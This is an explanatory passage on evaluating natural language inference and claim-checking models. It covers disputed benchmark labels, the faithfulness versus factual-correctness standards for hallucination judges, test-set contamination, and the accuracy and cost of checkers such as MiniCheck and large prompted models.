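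Ghosh and colleagues suspected that MultiNLI was a poor test because it may have been in the models' pre-training data, so they repeated the comparison with artificial languages, whose "sentences" are strings of symbols that follow invented grammar rules. A model passed if it gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with small errors. Fine-tuning was better on the language the examples came from. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was similar to the original. Grammar in an artificial language is far simpler than inference in English, but the result suggests that neither method has a built-in advantage on unfamiliar data.

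### Pairs on which people disagree

Some of the remaining errors reflect disagreement about the correct label. *Lost in Inference* examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's mistakes on MultiNLI and found all of them open to interpretation. The paper could check this against ChaosNLI, a dataset with labels from 100 people for each of about 1,500 MultiNLI pairs and about 1,500 SNLI pairs.

In one pair, the premise says that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis calls annexing Cuba a great idea. MultiNLI's label is contradiction, and 69 of the 100 people agreed. Llama answered "neutral", as did the other 31. In another, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis adds that there are no apologies about it. Here 48 people chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. Two people picked at random would agree with a probability of

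$$0.48^2 + 0.40^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.40$$

which is barely more than the 0.33 expected from random guessing. MultiNLI's label for this pair is contradiction. Llama gave the same answer and got credit for it, although the most common choice was entailment.

Replacing the original labels with the most common of the 100 labels for each pair changed 32% of the MultiNLI labels in this sample and 25% of the SNLI labels. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.7% on MultiNLI and from 64.6% to 67.3% on SNLI. Better labels removed some of its apparent errors, but it still disagreed with the most common label on almost a third of the pairs. The sample is harder than either dataset as a whole, so ordinary test pairs should have a smaller share of disputed labels.

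A model's uncertainty can also appear as probability spread over several labels. Larger models' probabilities were closer to the proportions of people who chose each label, and the match improved steadily during pre-training. But a second group of people matched those proportions much more closely than the models did, so a model's probabilities are a poor substitute for asking several annotators.

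### True statements that the premise does not support

A large language model learns many facts in pre-training, and this knowledge can conflict with the task because a hypothesis may be true without following from the premise. Someone checking a summary usually wants such a hypothesis flagged, while someone checking whether an answer is correct does not.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the two standards formally. Let $a$ be an answer, $R$ the reference text and $c$ any claim in the answer. A "faithfulness" standard marks the answer as faulty if

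$$\exists\, c \in a : R \not\models c$$

that is, if the reference fails to support at least one claim. A "factual correctness" standard marks it as faulty only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific claim is false in reality. Take the question of who wrote *Dracula*, with the reference "Bram Stoker". The answer "Bram Stoker, who was born in Dublin" is faulty by the first standard and correct by the second, because the birthplace is true but absent from the reference.

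The team had people use the second standard to label 900 answers from three language models. Two annotators agreed well on a subset, with a kappa of 0.81. Seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, then judged the same answers, as did an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on NLI datasets. All the automatic methods agreed with the human labels substantially less than the two annotators agreed with each other. An NLI model is bound to make errors here because it can only determine whether the reference supports the answer.

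For most combinations of judge and answering model, judges agreed with people more often and wrongly flagged fewer answers when the prompt asked whether an answer was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it. Their verdicts thus depended heavily on the standard in the prompt. The two most advanced judges responded differently to the change, so a judge's general ability does not reliably predict the effect. By contrast, a developer who checks summaries or chatbot answers against documents should tell the judge that a true statement still fails if the document does not support it.

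An instruction may not be enough to stop a model from using what it memorized in training. A stricter check keeps the claim and changes the evidence, as VitaminC does. A judge that relies on memory will give the same verdict both times, but a judge that relies on word overlap may do so too.

### Test pairs in the pre-training data

SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI have been on the web for years, so a large language model's training data may include their test pairs, and perhaps the labels. A high score could then reflect memorization, which would not carry over to new text.

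The *Lost in Inference* team could search for overlap because they had trained two models themselves and knew the data. They gave each test example a score, the percentage of its tokens that fall within an eight-token sequence also found in the pre-training data. Examples above a chosen threshold counted as contaminated. The estimated benefit is

$$\text{Gain} = \text{Acc}(\text{all examples}) - \text{Acc}(\text{uncontaminated examples})$$

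The gain was close to zero. HANS had almost no overlap, presumably because a program generated its sentences. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI did overlap at low thresholds, but the models scored no higher on those parts. The researchers think the overlap came mostly from the premises, which people had taken from public texts. Reading a premise beforehand doesn't reveal the label of a hypothesis that someone wrote later.

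The check is less informative for ANLI. Nearly every ANLI example shares an eight-token sequence with the training data, so at strict thresholds too few clean examples remain for a reliable comparison. The method also misses reworded or translated copies.

Ghosh and colleagues consider contamination a real problem with MultiNLI, and Boglioni and colleagues could not rule it out for OPT and OLMo2. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting memorised text from a model's behaviour, with mostly inconclusive results. They did find that the models had not memorised the test sets outright, which is consistent with scores near 50% on several of them. Outsiders cannot search a commercial model's secret training data for overlap with a test set, so newly written test pairs are the safest way to test such a model.

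### Checking claims against documents

Many developers now care more about whether a document supports a claim than about NLI benchmarks. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten human-labelled datasets of such judgements. The claims come mostly from summaries and chatbot answers. Each model kept the same cut-off across datasets, so the test resembles use on new text. The table gives mean balanced accuracy in percent and the cost of judging about 13,000 claims.

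| Model | How it learned the task | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompt only | 75.3 | $107 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Prompt only | 74.1 | $165 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompt only | 69.6 | $4.75 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 1.7 million NLI pairs | 61.0 | $7.39 |
| Flan-T5-large, 770 million | 163,000 ANLI pairs | 61.4 | $0.24 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | NLI pairs, with texts split into sentences | 67.9 | $0.85 |
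| MiniCheck-FT5, 770 million | 14,000 synthetic and 21,000 ANLI pairs | 74.7 | $0.24 |

MiniCheck-FT5 and the model trained on all of ANLI each have 770 million parameters, start from the same pre-trained network and cost the same to run. MiniCheck-FT5 scored 74.7% and the ANLI model scored 61.4%, so the 13.3-point difference comes from the training data. The 11-billion-parameter T5 did no better than the smaller ANLI model, which shows that size helps little when the training pairs don't resemble the task.

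MiniCheck's synthetic pairs focus on claims that need several pieces of evidence. In one of its two methods for creating them, a language model splits a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 then writes two sentences that support it only when taken together, and combines all the sentences into a document. Leaving out one sentence gives a second document that does not support the claim. The two documents are nearly identical but require different verdicts, like VitaminC's sentence pairs.

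ExpertQA, one of the ten datasets, covers specialists' questions. Every system scored between 52% and 60% on it, including the prompted models, the NLI models and a purpose-built checker. Difficult examples or doubtful labels are therefore a likelier cause of the low scores than any one model's training.

Both specialised and general-purpose models have since improved. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes a version of the benchmark expanded to eleven datasets, on which a specialised 7-billion-parameter model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and the GPT-4 models of the time. It was trained on synthetic data from the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Its developer, Bespoke Labs, reports a score of 77.4% in *Bespoke MiniCheck*.

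In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) tested newer prompted models on six of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. GPT-5 had the best mean macro F1, 85.9, followed by o3 and GPT-4.1 with 84.8. MiniCheck scored 81.4. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 72.5 when prompted and 83.7 after fine-tuning on the team's own examples, the same score as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those examples came from news and encyclopedia articles, while the tests also covered meetings, interviews and search results, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of text.

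That training data includes each error's type, such as a wrong person or a reversed cause, along with the evidence and a correction. A version of the model trained on the same examples with only "faulty" and "no error" as labels did much worse on the six outside datasets. More detailed labels may make it harder for the model to rely on shortcuts, because a cue that only signals an error is not enough to identify its type.

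Bai and colleagues also built a test of error types, on which their Qwen checker reached a balanced accuracy of 92.3%. It scored 81.5% on a second version, for which a different language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had written the errors. Most of the drop seems to reflect a harder test rather than the checker's reliance on patterns specific to the models that wrote its training errors. The model o3, which had no such training, fell by at least as much, from about 60% to 45%.

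### Costs and kinds of error

Small checkers remain useful because a single answer can require many checks. According to *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts. Comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. At the average prices in the LLM-AggreFact test, those checks would have cost $1.07 to $1.69 with GPT-4 and less than half a cent with MiniCheck-FT5. *MiniCheck* also notes that checking an answer with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as producing it.

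Speed and privacy are further reasons to use a dedicated checker. Bespoke Labs says its 7-billion-parameter checker takes about 200 milliseconds per check and can run on a laptop, so a company need not send its documents to an outside service. Since 2023, the software company Vectara has used a dedicated detector to rank language models by how often they add unsupported statements, as *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes. The team added a large language model as a judge because such detectors have weaknesses.

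Long explanations raise the cost of using a small model. The fine-tuned Qwen checker produces evidence, a reason and a correction for each sentence, and judging 519 claims with it cost $4.40. That is about 0.8 cents per claim, roughly what GPT-4 cost per claim in the earlier test. GPT-5 cost $23.90 for the same 519 claims.

Decision models avoid this expense because they return only a verdict and a probability. Liu and colleagues compared five of them with GPT-6 Sol on 2,675 chatbot answers, each with its source text. Perplexity's decision model and GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. Judging the whole set cost 9 cents with Perplexity's model and $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol.

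The equal scores conceal opposite mistakes. Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones. GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% but wrongly flagged 28.8%. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 answers are faulty:

| Model | Faulty answers found | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's model | 69 | 29 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 259 | 27% |

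GPT-6 Sol would suit a hospital that wants to catch nearly every unsupported statement and can pay people to review the flags. Perplexity's model would suit a service that blocks flagged answers automatically. Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may have occurred because it applied a stricter standard of support than the annotators did. If so, a clearer prompt or a higher cut-off could reduce them.

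GPT-6 Sol's confidence is of limited help in finding its mistakes. Across five kinds of error, it reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its wrong ones. The decision models were also overconfident, though mostly less so, and their confidence was good enough to choose which cases to send to a second model. When Perplexity's model passed its least certain cases to another decision model, balanced accuracy on the chatbot answers rose to 84.6%, about two points above GPT-6 Sol's, at no more than 3.3% of the cost. The same arrangement did not help with contradictions within a text, where GPT-6 Sol still led by 3.9 points.
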